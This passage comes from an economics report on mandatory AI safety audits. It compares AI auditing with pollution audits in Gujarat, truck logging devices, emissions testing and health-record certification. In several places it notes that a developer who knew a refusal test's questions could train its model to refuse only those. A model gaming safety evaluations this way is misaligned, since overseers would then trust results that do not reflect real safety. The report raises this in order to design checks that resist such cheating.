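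The penalty limits how much a captive buyer will pay. In the earlier example, a $4 million audit saves the developer $1 million in expected losses, so its net cost is $3 million. The maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip the audit and pay the penalty. For each later violation the maximum is $3 million, which equals the audit's net cost, so the developer would have no preference. Most large developers would also worry about publicity, so they would probably tolerate fees above these limits. High fees should eventually attract new auditors, who would bring fees down unless licensing kept them out.

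### Services that buyers cannot judge

An audit is a credence good, so buyers may not know what they needed or what they got. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit this. The expert can under-treat by doing too little to solve the problem, over-treat by doing more than it requires, or overcharge by billing for work that was never done. An AI auditor could skip a difficult test, recommend a needless one, or charge for six weeks of testing after doing two.

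In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Patients who can judge whether they need surgery apparently have less of it, although doctors' families may differ in other ways.

Markets can sometimes solve the problem without regulation. A garage that makes the same profit on a small repair as on a large one has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will choose honest prices of this sort under three conditions:

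- Customers are alike.
- It is much cheaper for one expert to do both the diagnosis and the repair than to split them between two.
- Customers can verify what work the expert did, or can hold the expert liable if the problem remains.

AI audits fit these conditions poorly. Developers' systems differ, and rules on independence often separate the company that finds a fault from the one that fixes it. Like the separation of doctors from pharmacies, this removes a motive for over-treatment, but the customer may have to pay two sets of experts to study the same system. A developer could check the auditor's records to see which tests were run, but liability does little to deter careless audits when a missed danger can stay hidden for years.

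AI audits are also worse than car repairs in this respect because a driver wants the car to work, while a developer may want only the certificate. Such a developer has no reason to complain about an audit that was too easy. Researchers have tested the theory of credence goods in laboratories and real markets, and Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) survey the work published since the original article.

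### Repeat business

An auditor has more reason to keep a client if it loses money on the first audit. Suppose the first audit costs the auditor $5 million, because its staff have to learn how the developer's systems work, and each later audit costs $3 million. If competition holds the fee at $4 million a year, the auditor loses $1 million in the first year and makes $1 million in each year after that. If the developer dismisses the auditor after a critical first report, the auditor never recovers its loss.

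*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a similar conflict among credit rating agencies. An agency can win business by understating risk, and the company that issues an investment can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings. Inflated ratings are most profitable when investors take them at face value. An AI developer that shopped around for a lenient auditor would likewise gain most if the public took "audited" to mean "safe".

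*Does Size Matter* (2000), a study of accounting firms, found that auditors were stricter with larger clients, although dependence on fees alone would make them more lenient. Among companies in financial trouble, larger clients were more likely to receive a formal warning that they might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had fewer of the accounting adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. A likely explanation is that a large client's failure does more damage to the auditor's reputation and brings larger lawsuits.

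AI auditors have less to fear from a bad audit for now, because the accidents that would expose it are rare and few courts have considered who would be liable. They also have few potential clients, since only six companies have made the White House pledge. That makes it difficult to follow the advice of Brundage and colleagues, who say auditors should not depend on a single client for a material share of their revenue. An auditor whose only clients were two of these companies, paying equal fees, would get half its income from each.

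### Selling both the risk and the remedy

A company can also profit from a danger in its own product by selling protection against it. In a letter to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, Senator Ron Wyden (2025) accused Microsoft of negligence that led to ransomware attacks on hospitals and other organisations. Reuters' *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025) quotes the letter as comparing the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services to their victims". This is a senator's accusation, not the finding of an investigation. But an AI developer could be in a similar position if it sold a model with weak safeguards and charged extra for a filter.

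Leaving the filter out isn't always profitable for the developer. If customers value the filter at $20 and know that the model needs one, the developer can include it and charge $20 more. The developer gains by leaving it out only under further conditions, for example if customers don't discover the danger until after they have bought the model, or if most of the victims are outsiders. A law that makes every business using a chatbot buy separate monitoring software could also make leaving out protection profitable, because it would guarantee a market for that software. Making the developer liable for harm would have the opposite effect.

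There are good reasons to let the same company sell both, since it knows the product best and may be able to fix it most cheaply. Car makers repair their own brakes for this reason. A conflict of interest is harder to excuse in an inspector. Brundage and colleagues note that many AI experts own shares in AI companies, so these experts could profit from a developer's growth while judging its safety.

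### Required spending and the broken window

The revenue of a new safety industry is not an economic benefit of the rule that created it, though supporters sometimes count it as one. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat explained why in an 1850 essay. A boy breaks a shopkeeper's window, and the glazier earns six francs for replacing it. Onlookers say the accident was good for trade, but they overlook that the shopkeeper would otherwise have spent the six francs on something else, such as shoes. He now has only a window, when he could have had a window and new shoes.

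A developer that pays $4 million for an audit has $4 million less to spend on other things, and the auditor's staff could have been doing other work. The payment also does not raise gross domestic product (GDP) if the developer's sales stay the same. GDP counts what each business adds after subtracting the services it buys from others, so the auditor and its suppliers add $4 million and the developer adds $4 million less.

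A good audit is more like a lock than a vandal. A lock is worth buying if it prevents a burglary, but a town with many burglars isn't richer because it sells many locks. A forecast of the safety industry's revenue therefore doesn't measure how much better off the country will be.

Trust is one possible exception. Brundage and colleagues argue that broad and lasting adoption of AI depends on credible scrutiny by independent experts. Six audits at $4 million each would cost $24 million a year. If they led hospitals to adopt a helpful diagnostic system that the hospitals would otherwise have rejected, the benefit to patients, minus the cost of running the system, could exceed that amount even if the audits prevented no accidents. This works only if the trust is deserved and the adoption is new, because a customer who switches from one developer to another adds little.

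Exports are another exception for the country that sells them. When a Japanese developer hires a British auditor, the fee is income for Britain. Britain's net gain is smaller than the fee because the auditor's staff could have earned money elsewhere. For the world, the fee only moves between countries. A British mandate on British companies produces no exports directly, although it might help British auditors develop skills that foreign customers want.

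### When a weak audit does harm

The useless audits discussed so far only waste money, but *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to auditing AI "can be actively harmful". Internal audits can turn into "safety-washing", which makes a company look safer than it is. External audits are better, but they need credible standards, and fixed standards go out of date. In early 2023, for example, a program called AutoGPT turned text-only models into agents that carried out multi-step plans. No internal audit had tested for that risk in advance.

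False assurance can cost more than the audit itself. The weaker audit in the earlier example cuts the chance of a $1.1 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose a clean report also leads customers to drop some of their own checks, which raises the chance by 0.5 points and expected harm by $5.5 million. The accident is then 0.3 points more likely than without the audit, which adds a net $3.3 million in expected harm to the $4 million fee.

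This happens only if people believe the report. They apparently believe similar reports in computer security, where companies routinely ask their suppliers for certificates. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous claim that the start-up Delve fabricated evidence for security certificates and sent customers to auditors who approved it without proper checks. Delve denies this and says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. If the claim is true, hundreds of companies may be relying on certificates that do not reflect their real security.

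Companies that might be audited have made a related argument. In comments to the NTIA, a US government agency, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a health insurers' group, called third-party audits "immature" as a way to detect bias. The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves. But if outside audits can give false assurance, self-assessment can do so more easily. Manheim and colleagues instead want a permanent board, similar to those in aviation and nuclear power, that would keep audit standards current and examine how developers build their systems as well as the finished models.

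### What each mechanism predicts

High fees are consistent with several of these mechanisms, but also with honest work that is expensive to do. The most useful evidence is therefore who supports which details of a rule and what a second examination finds.

| Mechanism | What one should observe if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation sought by industry | Assurance providers ask for restrictive licences, and few new firms enter despite high fees | Providers support open entry, and new firms bring fees down |
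| Bootleggers and Baptists | Commercial supporters want compulsory audits but oppose checks on their quality | They also support re-checks and penalties for poor audits |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large developers favour rules that cost smaller ones more, and prices rise as smaller developers leave | Large developers support exemptions, and smaller ones keep their share of the market |
| Captive buyers | Fees for the same work jump when the duty begins, especially where few sellers qualify | Fees stay close to the cost of the work |
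| Credence goods | Re-examination often finds missed faults, needless tests or charges for work not done | Re-examination mostly confirms the original audit |
| Repeat business | Auditors are more lenient when the client can dismiss them, and developers leave strict auditors | Findings are the same when someone else chooses and pays the auditor |
| Selling risk and remedy | Developers charge extra for protections that they could cheaply include | Developers include these protections as standard |
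| False assurance | Customers take more risks with audited systems, and accidents do not fall | Customers keep up their own checks, and accidents fall |

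## Experiments on who pays and chooses the inspector

The best test of whether auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. In an experiment reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 industrial plants to a new audit system for two years. The rest stayed under the old one.

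### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 a court ordered Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the experiment chose and paid its own private auditor, as AI developers do in Illinois. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000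 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

### The reform

The new system had four parts:

1. Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to accept the result.
2. Pooled funding: the auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Repeat measurements: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
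4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise measurements at plants under the old system. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with most readings just below it, but the colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded it.

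Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as compliant, but the colleges' measurements supported only about 56%. This gap of 29 percentage points is the rate of false "compliant" readings. Under the new system, this rate was about 5 points, roughly 80% lower.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not simply come from attracting better auditors. Some firms, 15 of them in the second year, worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system, where the client had no say over the firm's income and someone might check its work.

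### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports this as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

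The cuts also came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Plants slightly over the limit probably made few cuts because they had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

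Accurate audits may not change AI developers' behaviour as they changed behaviour in Gujarat. The regulator there was ready to punish what the reports revealed, but a developer with billions in revenue may have little fear of the $1 million Illinois penalty.

### What the reform cost, and who earned more

An auditor's average revenue per plant nearly doubled, from 24,000 to 45,000 rupees. But Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had skipped the measurements under the old system would spend an extra 26,000 rupees to do the work properly, which is more than the 21,000-rupee rise in the fee. The typical auditor may therefore have made slightly less from an honest audit than from a false one. The terms still attracted more auditors than the trial could use.

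The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the extra monitoring and the pollution-control equipment that plants bought. They value the benefits at $7,300 per plant. They call these figures tentative because the costs exclude running the equipment and the estimate of the damage from pollution may not suit local conditions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

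The trial cannot show which parts of the new system mattered, because every plant under it got the whole package. There were too few plants to test each part alone, and Duflo and colleagues expected some parts to fail on their own. If auditors get a higher fee but nobody checks their readings, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. Repeat measurements help less if plants still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient still win business. A randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

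There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, pay for accuracy and surprise re-checks. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump elsewhere. That timing is consistent with an effect of the pay, though something else could have changed at the same time. The surprise re-checks also seem to have made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, even though those plants still chose and paid them. So the threat of a re-check may also help when AI developers pay their own inspectors.

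The case for pooled funding and random assignment therefore rests on what they achieved together with re-checks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the trial's funders, Gujarat introduced set fees and random assignment in 2015, but four years later it still had no on-site repeat measurements. Officials read the auditors' reports instead. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain this. If the auditors were responsible, the outcome fits the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, since they kept the compulsory audits and avoided the checks on their quality. The 80% fall in false readings was achieved with the full package, so it may overstate what Gujarat's current system achieves.

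India's national government issued its own environmental audit rules in August 2025. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service exam candidates, lists random assignment of auditors among the rules' main features. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, an opinion article, argues that the audits will also need pooled fees and repeat audits.

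The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. The old system was so bad that almost any serious reform might have improved it. AI auditors with reputations to protect may be more honest to begin with, in which case a similar reform would achieve less.

### More inspections did much less

In a second experiment, which the same economists ran at the same time, the regulator doubled its own inspections of some plants but had to choose the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that these plants complied only slightly more than others, and suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten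 visits. In the researchers' simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The two experiments suggest assigning auditors at random but targeting extra inspections at the most likely offenders. An AI regulator could do both by randomly choosing each developer's auditor and ordering additional tests of the models that seem most dangerous. Simply requiring more audits would bring auditors more revenue, but the Gujarat inspections show that it might do little for safety.

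### Honesty in a laboratory market

Researchers can change one rule at a time more easily in a laboratory. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 students play the buyers and sellers of something like a car repair. In each of 16 rounds, a customer was equally likely to need a major or a minor repair, and only the seller knew which. A major repair cost the seller 6 points and a minor one 2. Customers could refuse to trade. If they traded, they paid the price whether or not the repair was sufficient, and received 10 points only if it was. The students exchanged their points for cash at the end.

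The researchers switched four rules on and off in every combination:

- Liability: the seller had to provide a repair that solved the problem.
- Verifiability: the seller could not charge for a major repair after doing a minor one.
- Reputation: customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition: customers could choose among four sellers.

The theory behind the experiment predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough to make the market work well. The results when at most one rule applied were as follows:

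| Rule in force | Customers who chose to trade | Major problems that got only a minor repair | Share of the possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible under the rule | 84% |

Verifiability made almost no difference, partly because sellers rarely set prices that rewarded honesty. With verifiability, sellers most often charged 6 points for a minor repair and 8 for a major one. This gave them a profit of 4 on the minor repair and only 2 on the major one, so they earned more by doing too little. Competition lowered prices and persuaded more customers to trade, but it did not make sellers more honest, presumably because customers could compare prices but not quality.

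The success of liability should be interpreted cautiously, because the computer removed the option of doing too small a repair, whereas a real customer would have to prove the fault in court. Even under liability, sellers charged for a major repair in 75% of the cases where they had done a minor one. Sellers were also more honest than the theory assumed. With no rules, 27% of them provided the right repair in every round.

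For AI, the most useful finding is that verifiability failed. It suggests that a log of the tests an auditor ran won't ensure that the auditor ran enough of them. Competition among auditors could likewise lower the price of audits without making them more thorough. If anything, conditions in the laboratory were more favorable than they will be in the AI market, because the laboratory's customers wanted a working repair and found out at the end of each round whether they had got one.

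### Which AI checks can someone repeat?

The re-checks in Gujarat worked because a second team could return within days, repeat the reading by the same method and compare it with a legal limit. Only some AI checks meet these conditions.

| AI check | What a second team could learn |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a model refuses a fixed set of dangerous requests | Whether the reported rate is correct, give or take some chance variation |
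| Comparing a lending system's error rates for different groups of applicants | Whether the reported rates are correct, if it has the same data |
| Checking that a developer followed its own safety procedures | Whether the records support the report, but not whether the procedures were any good |
| Red teaming | Whether the first team missed a flaw that the second team found, but not whether other flaws remain |
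| Estimating the chance of a catastrophe | Whether other experts agree |

The refusal test and the lending comparison most resemble a pollution reading. Suppose an auditor reports that a model complied with 1% of 1,000 dangerous requests, and a second team finds 6% when it repeats the test on the same version. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, so a regulator could tie the auditor's pay to accuracy, as in Gujarat. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model, and the questions would have to stay secret. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits in advance and could run their cleaning equipment on those days. A developer that knew the questions could similarly train its model to refuse those and few others.

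Red teaming is more like the car repair, because an inadequate job may be discovered later. If a second team finds a way around a model's safeguards, that shows the first team missed it. If the second team finds nothing, both may have missed the same flaw. An auditor can also miss a flaw through bad luck, which evens out only over many audits. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit, a regulator might need years to tell whether an auditor is careless or unlucky.

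Neither experiment helps much with estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose an auditor puts the risk from a model at 1 in 1,000 a year when it is really 1 in 100. Even at the true risk, ten years would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time, so a decade without one would be little evidence that the auditor was wrong. Pooled funding, which Anthropic has proposed for AI, would still remove the auditor's motive to please the developer. But without a re-check, nobody could confirm that this independence had improved the auditor's work.

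### A lottery with few auditors

Random assignment is also harder to arrange for frontier AI than for textile plants. Duflo and colleagues had dozens of certified audit firms to draw from, but few organisations can test a frontier model. If only two qualify, a developer could offer both consulting work before the draw.

Learning how a developer's systems work takes time as well. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs to learn about a complicated client. In the earlier example, an auditor's first audit of a developer costs $5 million and each later one $3 million. A new auditor every year would cost $5 million a year, while three-year assignments would average about $3.7 million a year.

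Brundage and colleagues recommend measures that would work even if the developer keeps choosing and paying its auditor. These include a public register of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers, limits on the other services an auditor may sell to its client, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the developer they audit. The old system in Gujarat also had rules for auditors but let the plants hire them, and it failed badly. However, the regulator there distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them, so the rules had little force. Stricter enforcement might make such rules work better for AI. Unannounced re-checks would be a sensible place to start, since they don't require changing who pays.

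## Statistical studies of required services in trucking, vehicle testing, medicine and accounting

Governments have long required companies in other industries to buy safety services, so researchers can study the effects. These rules were not assigned at random, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, so most of the studies compare companies that a rule affected with companies that it didn't. In these four sectors, the sellers resemble assurance providers, and the buyers resemble AI developers and the businesses that use AI.

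### Trucking: electronic logging devices

American law limits truck drivers' hours because tired drivers are more likely to crash. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020), a driver could then drive for up to 11 hours in a 14-hour working day before taking at least ten hours off. Drivers used to keep paper logs, which were easy to falsify. The federal truck safety agency's rule *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (FMCSA, 2015) required most drivers to switch by December 2017 to a device that connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving.

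The agency expected the rule to cost $1.84 billion a year, including just over $1 billion for new devices, and to produce $3.01 billion in benefits. It forecast 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year, which it valued at $572 million, less than a third of the cost. The other $2.44 billion was the estimated value of reduced paperwork, which was more than the rule's expected cost even without the safety benefits.

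The device makers also gained customers for their other products. According to Tunguz's *Motive S-1*, Motive, founded in 2013 as KeepTruckin, began with a tool for complying with the logging rule and had about $500 million in annual recurring revenue by 2025. That figure has since passed $600 million, according to *Motive IPO filing withdrawn after $1.3bn financing* (Dina, 2026).

Most of that money has little to do with the rule. FreightWaves' *Motive files for IPO, signaling next phase of fleet-tech arms race* puts the share from trucking and logistics at about 30% in September 2025, or roughly $150 million a year. That share also includes products such as dashboard cameras, and 89% of Motive's core customers used at least two of its products. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* notes that the required device is often one module of a larger fleet-management system. Counting a vendor's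 whole revenue therefore exaggerates the market a mandate creates, while counting only the required product misses the later sales it leads to.

Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the monitoring devices years before the law required them. University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that three supply-chain researchers, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, used eight of these companies as a comparison group for smaller ones that had mostly waited. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

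Independent owner-operators quickly became more compliant after the electronic logging device (ELD) rule. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MHL News, reports that 10.6% of their inspections found an intentional violation of the hours limits, such as a false log, before the rule. The share fell to 8.0% when the rule took effect and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The rate barely changed at large companies because they already had the devices and few violations.

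Crashes and unsafe driving did not follow the same pattern. The table compares weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and 2018.

| Type of company | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 11.6% | Up 43.4% |
| Two to six trucks | Up by a similar amount | Up 18.6% |
| Large companies | Slightly down, within the range of chance | Up 6.5% |

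The researchers suggest that drivers made up for lost hours by driving faster, since most are paid by how much they deliver. For example, a driver who used a false log to cover 700 miles in 12 hours would have averaged 58 miles per hour, but would need to average 64 to finish the trip within the legal 11 hours.

These are simple before-and-after counts, so part of the increase could reflect more trucks on the road. When the researchers adjusted for freight volumes and the number of registered companies, they still found no improvement in small companies' crashes. In their later published paper, unsafe-driving violations among single-truck companies rose 26%, well below the raw figure, while hours violations fell 43%.

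There is fairly strong evidence that the rule failed to cut small companies' crashes in its first nine months, but weaker evidence that it made the roads more dangerous. The second claim is weaker because eight very large companies are an imperfect guide to what would have happened to thousands of tiny ones without the rule. Drivers and companies may also have adapted to the rule after the data ended.

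It is fair to judge the rule by the safety gains FMCSA forecast, although a trade-press reply, FreightWaves' *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, objects that the rule's sole goal was to improve compliance with the hours limits. FMCSA said in the rule itself that better compliance would improve safety, and it counted the avoided crashes among the benefits.

### Devices that helped drivers cheat

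Some of the compliance may also have been false. Device makers have been able to certify their own products since 2016, and Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that some devices returned to the official list after the agency removed them. The agency announced stricter vetting in December 2025.

In November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off the list, the most it had ever removed at once. The makers withdrew 12 of them voluntarily. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the alleged fraud. Some makers let trucking companies call a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving. Others produced logs with speeds of up to 130 miles per hour, which made trips seem to have taken less time. At that speed, a 650-mile journey that took ten hours at 65 miles per hour would be logged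 as five.

These are the agency's allegations, and it can make mistakes or reverse its decisions. A week later it had reinstated one device, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026), though more than 100 were still off the list.

A trucking company that wants to break the limits on driving hours will pay for a device that hides the violation, so competition between device makers can make the required product worse for the public. The same could happen with AI monitoring software if a business wanted a report that always showed compliance. The American Trucking Associations, which represents buyers of the devices, now wants third-party certification to replace self-certification. That would create another required service, and its value would depend on who chose the certifiers and checked their work.

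### Vehicle testing: a lenient inspector down the road

Many American states require drivers to have their cars' emissions tested. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, count 27 states that leave the tests to competing private firms and 11 that run their own testing stations. In New York, the private firms are mostly garages, car dealers and petrol stations. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so the firms can't compete on price.

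*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million New York vehicle tests from 2007 to 2010. At those prices, the tests earned stations between $77 million and $189 million a year. Repairs were worth more. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and garages typically kept about half of such revenue as gross profit, which is about 40 times the higher test fee. A station therefore had good reason to keep the owner happy. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

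The researchers looked at whether stations passed more cars when they had more rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They allowed for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, and for the year of the test. On average, 93% of cars passed, and each extra rival raised the pass rate by between 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this meant that, by the researchers' estimate, each extra rival led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

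The number of rivals was not random, since garages cluster where there are many cars, and those cars might be cleaner for some reason the data missed. Three further comparisons make this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
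- Extra rivals had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- The effect of competition was larger for cars whose results were easier to fake.

The last comparison depends on how the test works. A car's computer stores a code when it detects a fault, and a mechanic can erase the code before the test. The computer then has to repeat its checks while someone drives the car. New York allowed cars from 2000 or earlier to have two unfinished checks and newer cars only one. A mechanic therefore had a better chance of getting an older car through before the fault code came back.

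New stations responded to competition with more leniency than established ones, apparently because they needed customers and could not attract them with lower prices. This is a concern for AI because nearly every auditor of frontier developers will be new to the work. A start-up looking for its first client may be under the same pressure as a new testing station, while a large accounting firm has a reputation to protect.

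The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, so the trial could not show how much each change mattered. New York provides some evidence on fixed fees, which did not prevent leniency there while customers could still choose the inspector. Enforcement did not eliminate leniency either, although the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of stations in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

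The effect per rival measures only the leniency that competition adds, not all the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its limits, over half of cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

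Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimates that 9.6% of car owners in Mexico City paid bribes of about US$20 to get round the test. A technician could test a clean car in place of a dirty one. If the technician used the same clean car several times in a row, consecutive readings would be suspiciously alike, and Oliva used this pattern to identify the centres where cheating was common. Oliva then used the centres with little cheating to estimate how likely each car was to pass an honest test, and modelled when owners would retake the test and when they would pay a bribe.

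The emissions tests still had some use. Seven per cent of New York's cars failed, and most owners then had to repair the car or spend at least $450 trying. But the tests removed less pollution than one would expect from the pass rates, and the stations earned the same fee for a false pass as for an honest one. An AI regulator could use Oliva's method where auditors make many similar measurements. If one auditor's results for different models were almost identical, for example, the regulator would have a reason to repeat those tests.

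### Medicine: subsidies for electronic health records

The HITECH Act of 2009 used money rather than a direct order to get American doctors and hospitals to replace paper records with electronic ones. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, for using certified software in approved ways. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors who did not use it this way. The federal government paid more than $35 billion in total.

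Software vendors received much of the subsidy money indirectly, because doctors and hospitals needed certified products to qualify. Revenue at Cerner, one of the largest vendors, doubled from about $1.7 billion in 2009 to about $3.4 billion in 2014, although some of that growth would have happened without the subsidies. The hospital market has since become concentrated. According to the research firm KLAS, Epic supplied about 42% of American acute-care hospitals at the end of 2024, and Oracle Health, which had bought Cerner, supplied about 23%. No study has shown how much of this concentration the Act caused, but deadlines and certification costs probably favoured vendors that already had a suitable product.

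The share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic record system rose from 9% in 2008 to 84% in 2015. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that could receive the payments with those that couldn't, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the yearly increase in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points after the payments began. Among the others, it rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference suggests that the Act added nearly eight points a year to adoption among eligible hospitals.

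Many hospitals would eventually have bought the software without subsidies. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2015) covers independent hospitals and uses a looser definition of adoption, which 48% of them already met in 2008. By 2011 the share was 77%. The researchers estimate that without the subsidies it would have been 67% in 2011 and reached 77% by 2013. They put the cost of each additional adoption at $48 million, because the government also paid hospitals that would have adopted anyway.

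Measuring an AI mandate by the sales that follow it can overstate its effect. If six developers buy audits after a law passes and five would have bought one anyway, the law added one audit, but the auditors' revenue would include all six.

The effect on patients is less clear. *The Effects of Health Information Technology on the Costs and Quality of Medical Care* (Agha, 2014) examined Medicare records from 1998 to 2005, before the Act. Billed charges rose by 1.3% after hospitals adopted the technology, with little change in deaths, complications or readmissions. *Electronic Health Records Associated with Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time to Mature* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) found signs of a delayed benefit in data from 2008 to 2013. For each electronic function a hospital had at the start, its death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher, but that rate then fell by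 0.09 points a year.

Hospitals that bought the software early may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the second study can't prove that the software saved lives. It does suggest that a study of only the first year could have led readers to reject a useful technology. The crash data on logging devices cover only nine months, so they could also miss a later benefit.

Certification was supposed to ensure that the software worked. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, a large vendor of records software for doctors' offices, agreed to a $155 million settlement with the US Department of Justice over claims that it had obtained its certificate dishonestly. To pass, the software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a standard database. The government alleged that the company had written only the 16 codes needed for the test directly into the software, and that the product did not reliably record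 some orders for scans and laboratory tests. The settlement did not include a finding of liability. A software technician who had worked with the product for New York City's government brought the complaint and received about $30 million of the settlement.

An AI developer that knew the questions on a refusal test could cheat in much the same way. A regulator could keep the questions secret and also reward people who discover cheating. The buyers of the records software had little reason to look for cheating themselves, since they needed the certificate to collect their subsidies.

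### Accounting: audits of internal controls

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a conviction for obstructing justice, which the Supreme Court later overturned.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report on their internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. It also requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls. The company still pays its auditor, but a board committee independent of management now appoints the auditor, and the Act bars the auditor from selling the company many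 kinds of consulting.

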